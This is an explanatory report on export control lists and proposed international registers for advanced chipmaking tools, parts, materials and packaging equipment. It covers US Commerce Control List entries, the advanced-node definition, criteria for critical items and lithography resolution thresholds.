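# Control lists for advanced chip manufacturing: which tools, parts, materials and packaging equipment are critical, and how the lists are kept current

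## How advanced chips are made and how a control list works

A control list is a legal list of items that nobody may export without a government's permission, or that their holders must declare. In chipmaking, such lists cover the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips, some of the parts and materials those machines need, and some of the equipment that stacks and packages the chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of this equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the entries on the US list, the Commerce Control List. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence call for a register, a list of items that every holder must declare and track, whether or not their sale is restricted.

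The main concern behind these lists is the frontier chip, meaning the kind of chip that trains and runs the most capable AI models, together with its stacked memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting a broad range of chipmaking equipment in October 2022. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) restated the reasoning that advanced chips can help China modernise its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance, and that domestic production would let China make the chips it cannot buy. A ban on chip sales therefore works only as long as the buyer cannot make the chips itself.

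### From blank wafer to finished package

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Most of those steps repeat a few basic operations.

The raw material is polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. A wafer maker melts it, grows it into a single cylindrical crystal (a boule), saws that into thin discs and polishes them. The maker often also adds a thin crystalline film, called the epitaxial layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments re IRS REG 120653 22* (2023), a trade body's submission on US tax rules, counts all of this as part of semiconductor manufacturing, although it happens before the wafer reaches a chip factory.

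In the factory, or fab, the wafer goes through a repeating cycle of steps. Deposition tools lay down a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor, in the most demanding cases one layer of atoms at a time. Lithography then prints the circuit pattern for that layer. A coating machine covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a scanner projects the pattern onto it from a plate called a mask. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, and etching tools cut away the film under the gaps, usually with plasma, an ionised gas.

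Shorter wavelengths of light print finer features. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, testified to a House subcommittee that DUV machines pattern most layers of every modern chip (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025).

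Ion implantation fires charged atoms of elements such as boron or phosphorus into chosen regions of the silicon, which changes how those regions conduct electricity. The impacts damage the crystal, so annealing tools briefly heat the wafer to repair it and settle the new atoms into place. Between steps, cleaning tools remove residue and particles with chemical baths and high-frequency sound waves. Measurement tools check the size and alignment of each layer and detect defects, since a fault in an early layer can ruin the layers above it. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them.

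The accelerator also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. A memory maker produces the individual chips, or dies, by much the same cycle, then etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to form connections called through-silicon vias. The maker thins the dies, stacks them and bonds them together. According to IEEE's *Three-dimensional Integrated Circuits*, stacking helps because long horizontal connections increasingly account for a chip's delay and power consumption, and short vertical ones add performance without finer lithography.

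Packaging joins separate dies into one unit. According to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online reference work, AI accelerators typically combine several logic dies with HBM stacks on a shared interposer, a slab of fine wiring that links them. The packaging firm mounts this assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board, then seals and tests it. Wafer processing is called front-end fabrication, and a separate company often handles assembly, packaging and testing.

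Control lists have to deal with several sorts of goods from this sequence:

- A **machine**, such as a scanner or an etching tool, carries out a production step and lasts for years.
- A **part** works only inside a machine. Vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, lenses and the moving stages that hold the wafer are all parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* treat a "component" as an item that is useful only together with an end item. Fabs buy parts for repairs, and rival toolmakers buy them to build machines of their own.
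- A **consumable**, such as photoresist or an etching gas, disappears in use, so the fab has to keep buying it.
- A **packaging tool**, such as a machine that bonds memory dies into a stack, is a machine too, but it works on chips whose transistors already exist.

The US list is organized slightly differently. It puts wafer-processing and packaging machines in one product group, which covers test, inspection and production equipment, and puts materials in their own group. Entries for machines can also cover parts "specially designed" for them.

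### Why equipment attracts regulators

Equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to McGuire. IAPS gives the same share and puts the total cost of a new fab at $10–20 billion, with single machines costing from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner. The share excludes operating costs and barely reflects photoresist and gases, though a fab cannot work without them.

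Chipmaking machines are expensive and few firms sell them, which gives regulators leverage. Five companies have 80–85% of the world market, according to McGuire: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The three countries also depend on one another, because the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only US firms make. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of the Chinese market, more than double their share in 2020.

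The testimony goes further, putting the five firms' share at 100% of the market for advanced lithography, etching, deposition and mask-making tools, and for all measurement and inspection tools. That is too strong, because Nikon, another Japanese company, sells DUV immersion scanners, and the testimony elsewhere counts Japanese companies among the makers of such machines. The claim is more likely to be true of the allied countries together than of the five firms.

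Because there are so few suppliers, a handful of governments can close off a technology. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop exports of EUV scanners to China. The scanners have only one supplier in the world, so that decision cut off every Chinese fab from EUV.

### The anatomy of a list entry

Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3B001, the main entry for chipmaking machines, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry within that group. Letters and numbers after a full stop identify paragraphs within the entry. For example, 3B001.f.1 is a paragraph on lithography machines.

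| Element | What it settles | For 3B001.f.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Item description | The kind of thing | Machines that align and expose wafers |
| Parameter | Which models of that kind fall under the entry | Limits on properties such as wavelength and alignment error |
| Destination | Where the control applies | Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them |
| Licence requirement | Which transactions need permission | Export, re-export from a third country, or transfer within the destination country |
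| Review policy | How BIS decides on an application | Case by case if BIS's separate rule on advanced-chip end uses does not apply |

A parameter is a measurable property that determines whether an item falls under an entry. It lets a government restrict the best machines of a type without restricting the ordinary ones. Sellers can also see the exact threshold, and some have designed products to fall just below it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes how Nvidia and AMD did this with AI chips for the Chinese market.

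The licence requirement also covers transfers within a foreign country. BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so a Chinese fab needs a licence to resell a listed machine to a neighbouring company. Moving a machine from a warehouse to its intended plant does not count as a transfer.

The review policy can matter as much as everything above it in the table, so anyone who reads only the item descriptions and parameters can misjudge how strict a list is. An applicant should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, whereas officials weigh each sale under case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from the first policy to the second, including Nvidia's H200, an AI chip. Exporters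 still needed a licence for the H200, but they had a better chance of getting one. By May 2026 the bureau had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Controls on countries and controls on buyers

A country-wide control requires a licence for sales to any buyer in a country, while an end-user control requires one only for sales to named companies or factories, which the United States mostly names on its Entity List. The two also usually differ in the range of items they cover. McGuire describes a US country-wide ban on a set of tools needed for advanced production and their specially designed components, and a separate ban on selling any US tool to an advanced Chinese fab. BIS also has end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item, so an unlisted machine sold to an unlisted company can need a licence if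 it will help make advanced chips.

End-user controls restrict sales to named companies and leave other trade alone. BIS says it calibrated its rules to affect advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", but concedes that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. Companies can also easily change their names, and regulators can easily miss a company. The strictest parts of the December 2024 equipment controls apply to only 16 named Chinese entities, according to the Congressional Research Service. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a leader in China's effort to make HBM, is not on the Entity List and can buy US equipment. BIS also found that some Chinese firms had passed controlled equipment to SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, which is on the list.

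In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of this gap with a rule that extended the restrictions to any firm at least half-owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule under a trade agreement with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would cover a subsidiary only if its parent company had already been listed. McGuire argues from such cases that measures against named entities cannot keep pace with China's new fabs and complex corporate structures, and that only country-wide controls on all equipment capable of advanced production will work. The record of evasion supports the first claim fairly well. The second also depends on how much legitimate trade a government is willing to give up, because many of the same machines make older chips for cars and appliances.

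The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to many tools made abroad. A foreign-made tool bound for a restricted destination or buyer can need a US licence if its maker used specified US technology or software to produce it, or if it contains an item, such as a chip, from a plant that uses US-designed equipment. BIS presumes that US tools were used in making every chip, so a Dutch or Japanese machine that contains even one chip may fall under the rule.

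BIS wrote two versions of this rule for chipmaking tools in December 2024. One covers a set of advanced tools sent to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and the other covers a wider range of tools sent to designated companies on the Entity List. Both largely exempt shipments from a group of countries with their own export controls, which has allowed some supply to continue. In November 2025 McGuire reported that SMIC South, the site of China's largest production line for 7-nanometre chips, was completely cut off from US technology but was still receiving tools and maintenance from allied countries.

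### What counts as an advanced-node chip

Many of these controls depend on whether a factory makes "advanced-node" chips, so the meaning of that term decides a good deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version current on 11 August 2026, cover a chip that meets any one of these criteria:

- **Logic:** the chip uses a non-planar transistor architecture, or a production technology node of 16/14 nanometres or less.
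- **NAND memory**, the kind that stores data without power: 128 layers or more.
- **DRAM**, the working memory that also goes into HBM: a memory cell area of less than 0.0026 square micrometres, a memory density greater than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list this definition among the main changes in BIS's rule of 19 November 2026. McGuire's testimony wrongly gives the NAND threshold as 144 layers; it was already 128 in the 2022 rule. The testimony also gives a DRAM test, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, that BIS has since replaced.

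In a planar transistor, the current runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up as a fin or is surrounded by the gate that switches the current. "16/14 nanometres" is the name of a manufacturing generation, and no feature on the chip has to be that size. BIS ties the phrase to a 2016 industry roadmap so that a company cannot escape the rule by renaming its process.

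The DRAM limits are physical measurements. The cell-area limit of 0.0026 square micrometres is the area of a square about 51 nanometres on a side. A 16-gigabit die exceeds the density limit if its area is below 80 square millimetres. For a stack, BIS divides the total capacity by the stack's footprint, so with eight dies of the same size, each needs only an eighth of the density that a single die would need to reach the limit. Stacked memory made on older equipment can therefore count as advanced.

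The definition applies to the parts of the regulations that cover foreign-made items, end uses and end users. It classifies a factory by its output, while the parameters in entries such as 3B001 classify machines. A chipmaker close to the threshold has good reason to stay below it, at least in its reported figures. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that CXMT recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell below the October 2022 thresholds.

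"Advanced-node" also differs from "frontier". The processor in a recent phone meets the advanced-node definition because it has non-planar transistors, though nobody trains large AI models on it. An AI accelerator cannot work without its interposer, but the interposer falls outside the definition because it is neither logic nor memory.

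## How items are judged critical and sorted into tiers

Governments and AI-governance researchers list chipmaking items for two purposes, and which items count as critical depends largely on the purpose. A denial list keeps items from a rival, while a register under an international AI agreement tracks items everywhere, including in the countries that run the agreement.

### Denying items and tracking them

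The US control list is a denial list. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security described controls on chipmaking equipment and parts as central to countering China's plans for more advanced-node capacity. An item belongs on a denial list only if China cannot readily get it elsewhere. If a Chinese toolmaker already sells a good enough etching machine, a US licence requirement on the same kind of machine loses an American exporter a sale and barely slows the fab that wanted it.

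A register has to include that Chinese machine because it can help make AI chips just as an American one can. Inspectors who counted only American machines would miss a fab full of Chinese ones. For the same reason, a register has to cover fabs in Arizona and Taiwan as well as Shanghai. It also has to cover machines that fabs bought years ago as well as new sales, whereas a denial list mostly governs future sales.

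Ordinary uses also count more against putting an item on a denial list than on a register. Denying China a machine that makes both AI chips and car chips takes it away from the makers of car chips too. Registering the machine only requires them to file declarations and receive inspectors, so a register can cover more shared equipment. A register works poorly for anything that is hard to count, such as a gas. A denial list works better for such items because the supplier only has to stop shipping, although a middleman in a third country can still resell them to China.

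### A register in three tiers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register as one part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments halt AI training runs above a set amount of computation. The register is meant to stop anyone from making AI chips in secret. Other parts would log how many chips each declared fab makes and track those chips from owner to owner.

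Tier 1, "core manufacturing and design hardware", has five items:

- EUV scanners, including the High-NA generation, whose wider-angle optics print finer features.
- Advanced electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out circuits, and the IP cores that go with it, which are ready-made circuit blocks.
- Advanced machines for ion implantation and wafer annealing.
- Measurement and inspection tools from specialised suppliers such as KLA and Applied Materials.
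- Key optics and lasers, such as lenses from Zeiss SMT and lasers from Cymer, both of which go into scanners.

Tier 2 covers critical components and consumables:

- EUV masks, the blanks that mask makers pattern, and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep particles off a mask.
- Specialty photoresists, and very pure process gases such as tungsten hexafluoride and disilane.
- Parts of process chambers that consist of high-purity quartz or silicon carbide.

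Tier 3 is advanced packaging equipment:

- Hybrid bonding machines, which join the metal contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, either wafer to wafer or die to wafer.
- Equipment for producing HBM and for packages such as CoWoS, a process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that puts processors and HBM on a shared interposer.

These tiers sort items only by kind. A Tier 1 scanner and a Tier 3 bonder face the same declarations, records and inspections, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention sets different duties for each schedule of chemicals. The sorting is also slightly inconsistent. EDA software is listed under "hardware", and scanner lenses share a tier with whole machines even though they are parts, while process chamber parts are in Tier 2. These inconsistencies would matter only if items were treated differently, for example if inspectors ran short of time and had to start with Tier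 1.

More seriously, the list has no DUV immersion scanners and no etching or deposition machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer it as a set of examples and say that it needs regular updating. But China makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so if an agreement adopted the list as it stands, a country could equip a similar production line without declaring any of its lithography, etching or deposition machines. The main US entry, by comparison, has 18 paragraphs on deposition equipment alone.

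The register also lacks parameters, so a fab manager would have to guess whether an implanter is "advanced" or a photoresist is "specialty". That is excusable in a first sketch, but if two countries guessed differently, each would suspect the other of hiding something.

#### Declarations, tags and inspections

An international body would run the register, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It could be a treaty organisation or a looser arrangement among the main chip-producing countries. Toolmakers, component makers and operators of advanced fabs would have to declare to it.

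Each transfer of a listed item would go into a tamper-resistant record, and customs officers would help catch diverted shipments. Physical parts would carry a barcode, a QR code or an RFID tag, which can be scanned by radio. Auditors would check the paperwork along the supply chain, and inspectors would visit both suppliers and fabs. Companies further down the chain would also have a duty to check whom they deal with.

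The system compares different parties' accounts of the same item. If a toolmaker declares that it sold ten inspection machines to a fab, but the fab can show inspectors only nine, either one of the declarations is false or a machine has gone somewhere else. Al Ramiah and colleagues list undeclared transfers and mismatched inventories as the events that would trigger penalties. An offender could lose access to regulated items, and governments could put export controls on the firm or impose joint sanctions.

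Most of these penalties are effective only while the offender still needs outside suppliers. A country that could make all its own tools would have much less to fear from losing access to foreign ones. The register therefore depends on the same scarcity as a denial list, though its purpose is different.

Tags work far better for machines with serial numbers than for much of Tier 2. Once a fab has used a cylinder of tungsten hexafluoride, for example, an inspector can scan only the empty cylinder. The proposal cites a precedent that suits materials better, the US conflict minerals rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. Those rules use documents, third-party audits and central registries to trace the origin of tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which are also bulk goods. For a chip register, quantity matters more than origin, because a fab that uses twice the photoresist its declared output requires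 is probably making undeclared chips.

### A shorter list that starts from production

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has drafted an agreement that would require much of the same information but starts from fewer items. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onwards.

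Article VI of the draft deals with chip production. In its commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI suggests that monitoring could start with HBM production, logic die fabrication, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, along with "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". The other items are activities, and EUV machines are the only manufacturing machines it names.

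The list can be this short because so few plants make these chips. According to the commentary, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could count the chips directly instead of inferring output from purchases of gas or quartz. They could also let phone processors from the same lines pass, since AI chips can be identified by their large HBM capacity and matrix multiplication circuits. The commentary notes that these features describe only current AI chips and that designs will change.

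Monitoring known plants does little to find an unknown one. Of MIRI's starting items, only the EUV scanner would give early warning of a secret logic fab, and not if the fab ran a 7-nanometre line with DUV machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues' longer list includes implanters, inspection tools and chamber parts, which would give more chances to notice such a fab, but it would also require many more declarations from companies that have nothing to do with AI. DUV immersion scanners are the obvious addition to both lists because they are large, only ASML and Nikon sell them, and no advanced line works without them.

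Unlike the three-tier register, Article VI also treats some goods more strictly than others. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. According to the commentary, an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can make chips for many. A country could join the agreement, build a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

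Members of the agreement would supply neither chips nor equipment to states outside it, partly to encourage those states to join. MIRI's scheme is therefore a register for members and a denial list for everyone else. The denial list works only if outsiders cannot make the equipment themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and they warn that the longer it takes, the more likely supply-chain bottlenecks are to ease.

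### Tiers of restriction on the US list

The US list has no numbered tiers, but its entries for chipmaking machines work as tiers because each carries a different restriction. One kind of machine can appear in several of them. DUV immersion scanners show this well. They can all print features of 45 nanometres or less, and what separates them is overlay, the error in aligning one layer of the pattern with the layer below:

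- With an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, the scanner falls under 3B001.
- Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, it falls under 3B993.
- Above 2.40 nanometres, it falls under 3B991, with most of the older equipment.

The table follows the entries in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026. The destinations and review policies come mainly from the June 2026 version of the eCFR's *Regional stability* section. Country Groups A:1, A:5 and A:6 are mostly US allies and partners. China is in both D:1 and D:5.

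| Entry | What it covers | Where the licence requirement applies | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001, paragraphs c.1.a, c.1.c and q | Two types of dry-etching machine; EUV masks | Worldwide, with an exception for countries that have equivalent controls | Presumption of approval for A:1, A:5 and A:6; presumption of denial for D:1 and D:5; case by case elsewhere |
| 3B001, the rest of paragraph c, all of d, k to n, p and r, and items a.4, f.1, f.5 and f.6 | The best scanners, etching, deposition and cleaning machines; EUV pellicles; machines that apply and develop EUV photoresist | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial for most Chinese buyers if the rule on advanced-chip end uses applies; otherwise generally case by case |
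| 3B001, remaining paragraphs | Machines that grow non-silicon layers, some ion implanters, mask-writing machines, EUV mask blanks | Countries marked in "NS Column 2" of the US country chart, which leaves out most close allies | General national-security policy |
| 3B993 | Scanners, etching and deposition machines somewhat below the 3B001 limits; some annealing, cleaning and inspection machines | Designated companies on the Entity List | Set company by company on the Entity List |
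| 3B994 | Volume-production ion implanters in set ranges of current and energy; optical tools that measure non-planar transistors | The same designated companies | Set company by company on the Entity List |
| 3B991 | A wide range of other chipmaking equipment, including older scanners and some packaging machines | A few countries under anti-terrorism controls | Anti-terrorism policy |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) created the requirement in the worldwide row and the exception for countries that have equivalent controls. A row that covers more countries does not always contain more important machines. The "NS Column 2" row covers more countries than the D:5 row, but its machines are generally less important for frontier chips.

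#### The buyer can override the entry

A separate rule on end uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in the version updated in February 2025, covers every item under US jurisdiction, listed or not. The seller needs a licence if it knows the item will help make chips at an advanced-node factory in Macau or a D:5 country. If the seller knows that the factory makes chips but not how advanced they are, it still needs a licence for any equipment, materials, software or technology in the list's electronics category.

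A machine's tier therefore depends on its buyer as well as its code. A 3B991 machine needs no licence to go to a Chinese fab that makes only older chips, provided the fab is not on the Entity List. If the fab makes advanced-node chips, the same machine needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse. But BIS reviews the application case by case if a foreign-made product outside the rule performs the same function.

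The end-use rule for advanced-node factories excludes the designated companies because the Entity List already sets the terms for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks these companies with a "Footnote 5". Its *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk of ...* (December 2024) restricts shipments of foreign-made tools to them more tightly under 3B993 than under 3B994. For example, a toolmaker headquartered in one of the exempt allied countries might ship from a plant outside Country Group A:5. If its tool falls under the foreign direct product rule, it needs a US licence to send a designated company a 3B993 machine, but not a 3B994 machine. BIS apparently considers controlling 3B993 machines worth more friction with allies.

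#### The same items on both lists

The US entries and the three-tier register often treat the same item differently. EUV masks are in the register's second tier, but the US list puts them in its widest control, alongside two kinds of etching machine. The register includes tungsten hexafluoride, which has no entry in the US materials group for electronics. It also includes disilane, but the US group covers silicon hydrides such as disilane only if they contain specially enriched isotopes. The register includes quartz chamber parts, while US entry 3B991 expressly excludes quartz furnace tubes and liners for the machines it covers. The register omits etching and deposition machines, which make up much of US entry 3B001.

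The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Quartz tubes are a poor target for export denial if many firms can make them, but an inspector might still be interested in large deliveries to an unknown address. The rest of the difference probably arises because the US list is further developed, since BIS has had to decide exactly which machines its exporters may sell and Al Ramiah and colleagues have not. An item missing from the US list may still be controlled, because the end-use rule covers unlisted gases and quartz parts bound for an advanced fab if they are under US jurisdiction.

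### Five tests for a critical item

Five tests underlie these lists, though no list here openly applies them all. Al Ramiah and colleagues justify their choice of items as necessary for frontier manufacturing, highly concentrated and difficult to replicate. MIRI's commentary adds side effects on other chips and ease of monitoring. BIS has long described the machines it controls as "essential" to advanced-node production, and the MATCH Act, a US bill, would put its own test into law.

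**Necessity.** An item can be necessary for a fab to make frontier chips in two senses. In the strict sense, no other method works at all. In the looser and more common sense, another method works but takes more steps, costs more or ruins more chips. An item that is necessary only in the looser sense can still be worth denying, because that makes the rival's chips fewer and more expensive. But the looser sense is a weaker basis for a register, since a determined government may pay the extra cost.

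Suppliers should be counted by country as well as by firm, and the count should include only firms that can deliver the right grade in volume. Five suppliers in one allied country are easier to control than two in countries that disagree on controls. US rules reflect this in several places. For example, BIS drops its country-wide licence requirement for some foreign-made machines if the exporting country lists the same item and applies the same review policy.

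**Time to replace** is the hardest test to apply because it requires a forecast. An estimate is of little use without a definition of replacement, since a laboratory prototype may be years away from a machine that runs all day in a fab. The control itself can also shorten the time. For example, an item that would otherwise have taken ten years to replace may take six after a ban. BIS reports that China has responded to the equipment controls by funding domestic toolmakers, supporting research and building alternative supply.

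One test is how much an item is used to make ordinary chips, because controlling it also disrupts trade unrelated to advanced chips. A good technical parameter, such as overlay for scanners, can reduce that disruption. Where none exists, a government has to choose between restricting all trade in the item and restricting only sales to certain buyers.

**Counting and tracing.** An item is easy to count and trace if few units exist, each has a serial number, and an inspector can find it where the owner says it is. It is hard to track if a fab uses it up, a worker can carry it out of the building, or anyone can copy it. EDA software is the extreme case, and the register places it in the first tier even though the proposal's barcodes and tags are poorly suited to software.

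A denial list depends most on the number of suppliers and how long an item takes to replace, while a register depends most on necessity and traceability. If a government combined all five tests into one score per item, the resulting list would serve neither purpose well.

### Four items compared

An EUV scanner is a machine, a radio-frequency (RF) power generator is a part, photoresist is a consumable, and a hybrid bonder is a packaging tool. The RF generator powers the plasma in an etching or deposition machine. "Open" marks the entries that neither the US regulations nor the two AI proposals settle.

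| Test | EUV scanner | RF power generator | Photoresist | Hybrid bonder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | High for leading logic chips, but 7-nanometre chips are possible without it | High, because plasma etching depends on it | High, because optical lithography cannot work without it | Depends on the package design |
| Number of suppliers | One | Open | Open, and likely to differ by wavelength | Open |
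| Time to replace | Long, but no firm end date | Open | Open | Open |
| Use in ordinary chips | Phone processors, but not older chips | Extensive | Extensive, except for EUV grades | Open |
| Counting and tracing | Easy | Possible, but parts are easy to move | Hard after delivery | Fairly easy |

The EUV scanner has the strongest evidence and comes closest to passing every test. Its only maker, ASML, knows where it has delivered each machine, and the machines are so large and expensive that an owner could hardly lose track of one. ASML still has no rival supplier seven years after the Dutch government stopped sales to China. The scanner is weakest on the necessity test, because a fab can make some advanced chips without EUV, as China has done at 7 nanometres. This hardly weakens the case for denying China the scanners, since the ban still keeps Chinese fabs from the cheapest route to better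 chips. It is a bigger problem for a register that relies on EUV scanners alone to reveal a secret fab.

RF generators are hard to classify because advanced etching machines need them but ordinary ones use them too. The strictest US paragraph on dry etching, 3B001.c.1.c, covers machines that combine three features: an RF source with a pulsed output, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled heating or cooling elements. Pulsed power is evidently part of what makes these machines advanced. But RF power also appears in the notes to 3B991 as a normal setting on ordinary etching machines, so a control on all RF generators would affect the whole industry.

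No machine entry lists RF generators as a separate item, but an entry can cover one as a "specially designed" component of a listed machine. The end-use rule also requires a licence for any item on the US list that will help build chipmaking equipment in China, including listed generators bound for a Chinese toolmaker. Whether a stricter control would be worthwhile depends mainly on how many suppliers there are, and that count is missing. Denying exports would hinder both the repair of foreign machines and the production of Chinese ones if only a few allied firms can make generators with the right pulsed output, but it would achieve very little if Chinese firms already make adequate generators.

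Photoresist is necessary but hard to trace, so whether it belongs on a list depends largely on the list's purpose. It suits a list meant to restrict supply, because a supplier who stops shipping resist can slow machines that the fab bought years ago, which a scanner ban cannot do. But a bottle of resist is close to the worst possible item for a register, and inspectors could realistically track at most each supplier's total deliveries to each fab.

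The US list divides resists by wavelength, and its stricter control covers the resist that matters less to Chinese production. EUV resists fall under 3C002, which has a national-security control, while resists for wavelengths from 193 to 370 nanometres fall under 3C992, which has only the anti-terrorism control. A Chinese fab without an EUV scanner has little use for EUV resist in production, so restricting it adds little to the scanner ban. The 193-nanometre resist that China's most advanced lines use every day needs a US licence only if it is under US jurisdiction and the buyer, or what the buyer makes, triggers the requirement. Denying that resist to all of China would harm advanced production more, but it would also affect a great many fabs that make older chips.

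Hybrid bonders are easy to count, but their importance is uncertain. Dies can be joined in other ways, so the machines are critical only to the extent that frontier processors or HBM come to rely on them. The US list does not name them. Its nearest entry, in 3B991, covers die bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term for circuits that combine separate components on one base, and is not specific to hybrid bonding. The strict controls on HBM production apply to other equipment, such as the machines that etch through-silicon vias.

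The end-use rule might not cover the bonder either, because it excludes packaging steps that "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level". It is unclear how this exclusion applies to stacked memory. Under BIS's density limit for stacks, bonding eight less advanced dies together can turn them into an advanced-node product, which looks very much like a change in technology level. BIS invites exporters who are unsure to ask for an advisory opinion.

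Some of these four judgements are therefore much more certain than others. The EUV scanner belongs on both kinds of list. For the other three items, a sound decision on denial requires a count of suppliers for each grade, an estimate of how long China would need to replace them, and, for the hybrid bonder, the share of sales that goes to ordinary chips. Adding an item to a register requires less evidence. Registering hybrid bonders now would place little burden on their owners, and recording each machine at its first sale is much easier than tracking it down once it turns out to matter.

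## Machines: lithography, etching, deposition and measurement

*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes "advanced node" equipment, which does a job that only advanced chips need, from "node-agnostic" equipment, which makes both advanced and ordinary chips. The difference explains many of the parameters on the US list. If a machine deposits a metal that only the newest chips contain, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write a control for that process that doesn't affect older fabs. Immersion scanners are much harder to control this way because a fab can use the same scanner to print car chips and AI chips. The 12 August 2026 version of BIS's *The Commerce Control List* gives the current limits for each class of machine.

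### Lithography and the resolution formula

Fabs still use five kinds of lithography machine, from oldest to newest: i-line, krypton fluoride (KrF), dry argon fluoride (ArF), ArF immersion and EUV. I-line machines were widespread by the mid-1980s and immersion machines date from the mid-2000s, according to CSIS. Both ArF kinds use 193-nanometre light, but immersion machines have water between the lens and the wafer, where dry machines have air. ASML has 90% of immersion shipments, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Nikon is the other supplier.

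An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin per second, which turns each droplet into a glowing plasma. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Wavelength is the only parameter BIS needs to control these machines, and 3B001.f.1.a covers every wafer scanner that uses a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. This limit does little harm to makers of older chips, who don't need EUV.

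For scanners with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, BIS starts with the "minimum resolvable feature size", a measure of the finest detail that the machine can print:

minimum feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and a wider cone gives a sharper image. K stands for the other things that affect sharpness, such as the resist and how light strikes the mask. BIS sets K at 0.25, the theoretical limit for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, and the cut-off at 45 nanometres. The Official Journal of the European Union (2022) gives the same cut-off for the EU's list at the time, but with a K of 0.35. The table shows the results for each K at typical top-end apertures.

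| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result with K = 0.25 | Result with K = 0.35 | Position on the US list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 72.6 nm | Above the cut-off, so with older equipment in 3B991 |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 50.0 nm | Below the cut-off, so overlay decides the entry |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 14.3 nm | 3B001 because of its wavelength |
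| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8.6 nm | 3B001 because of its wavelength |

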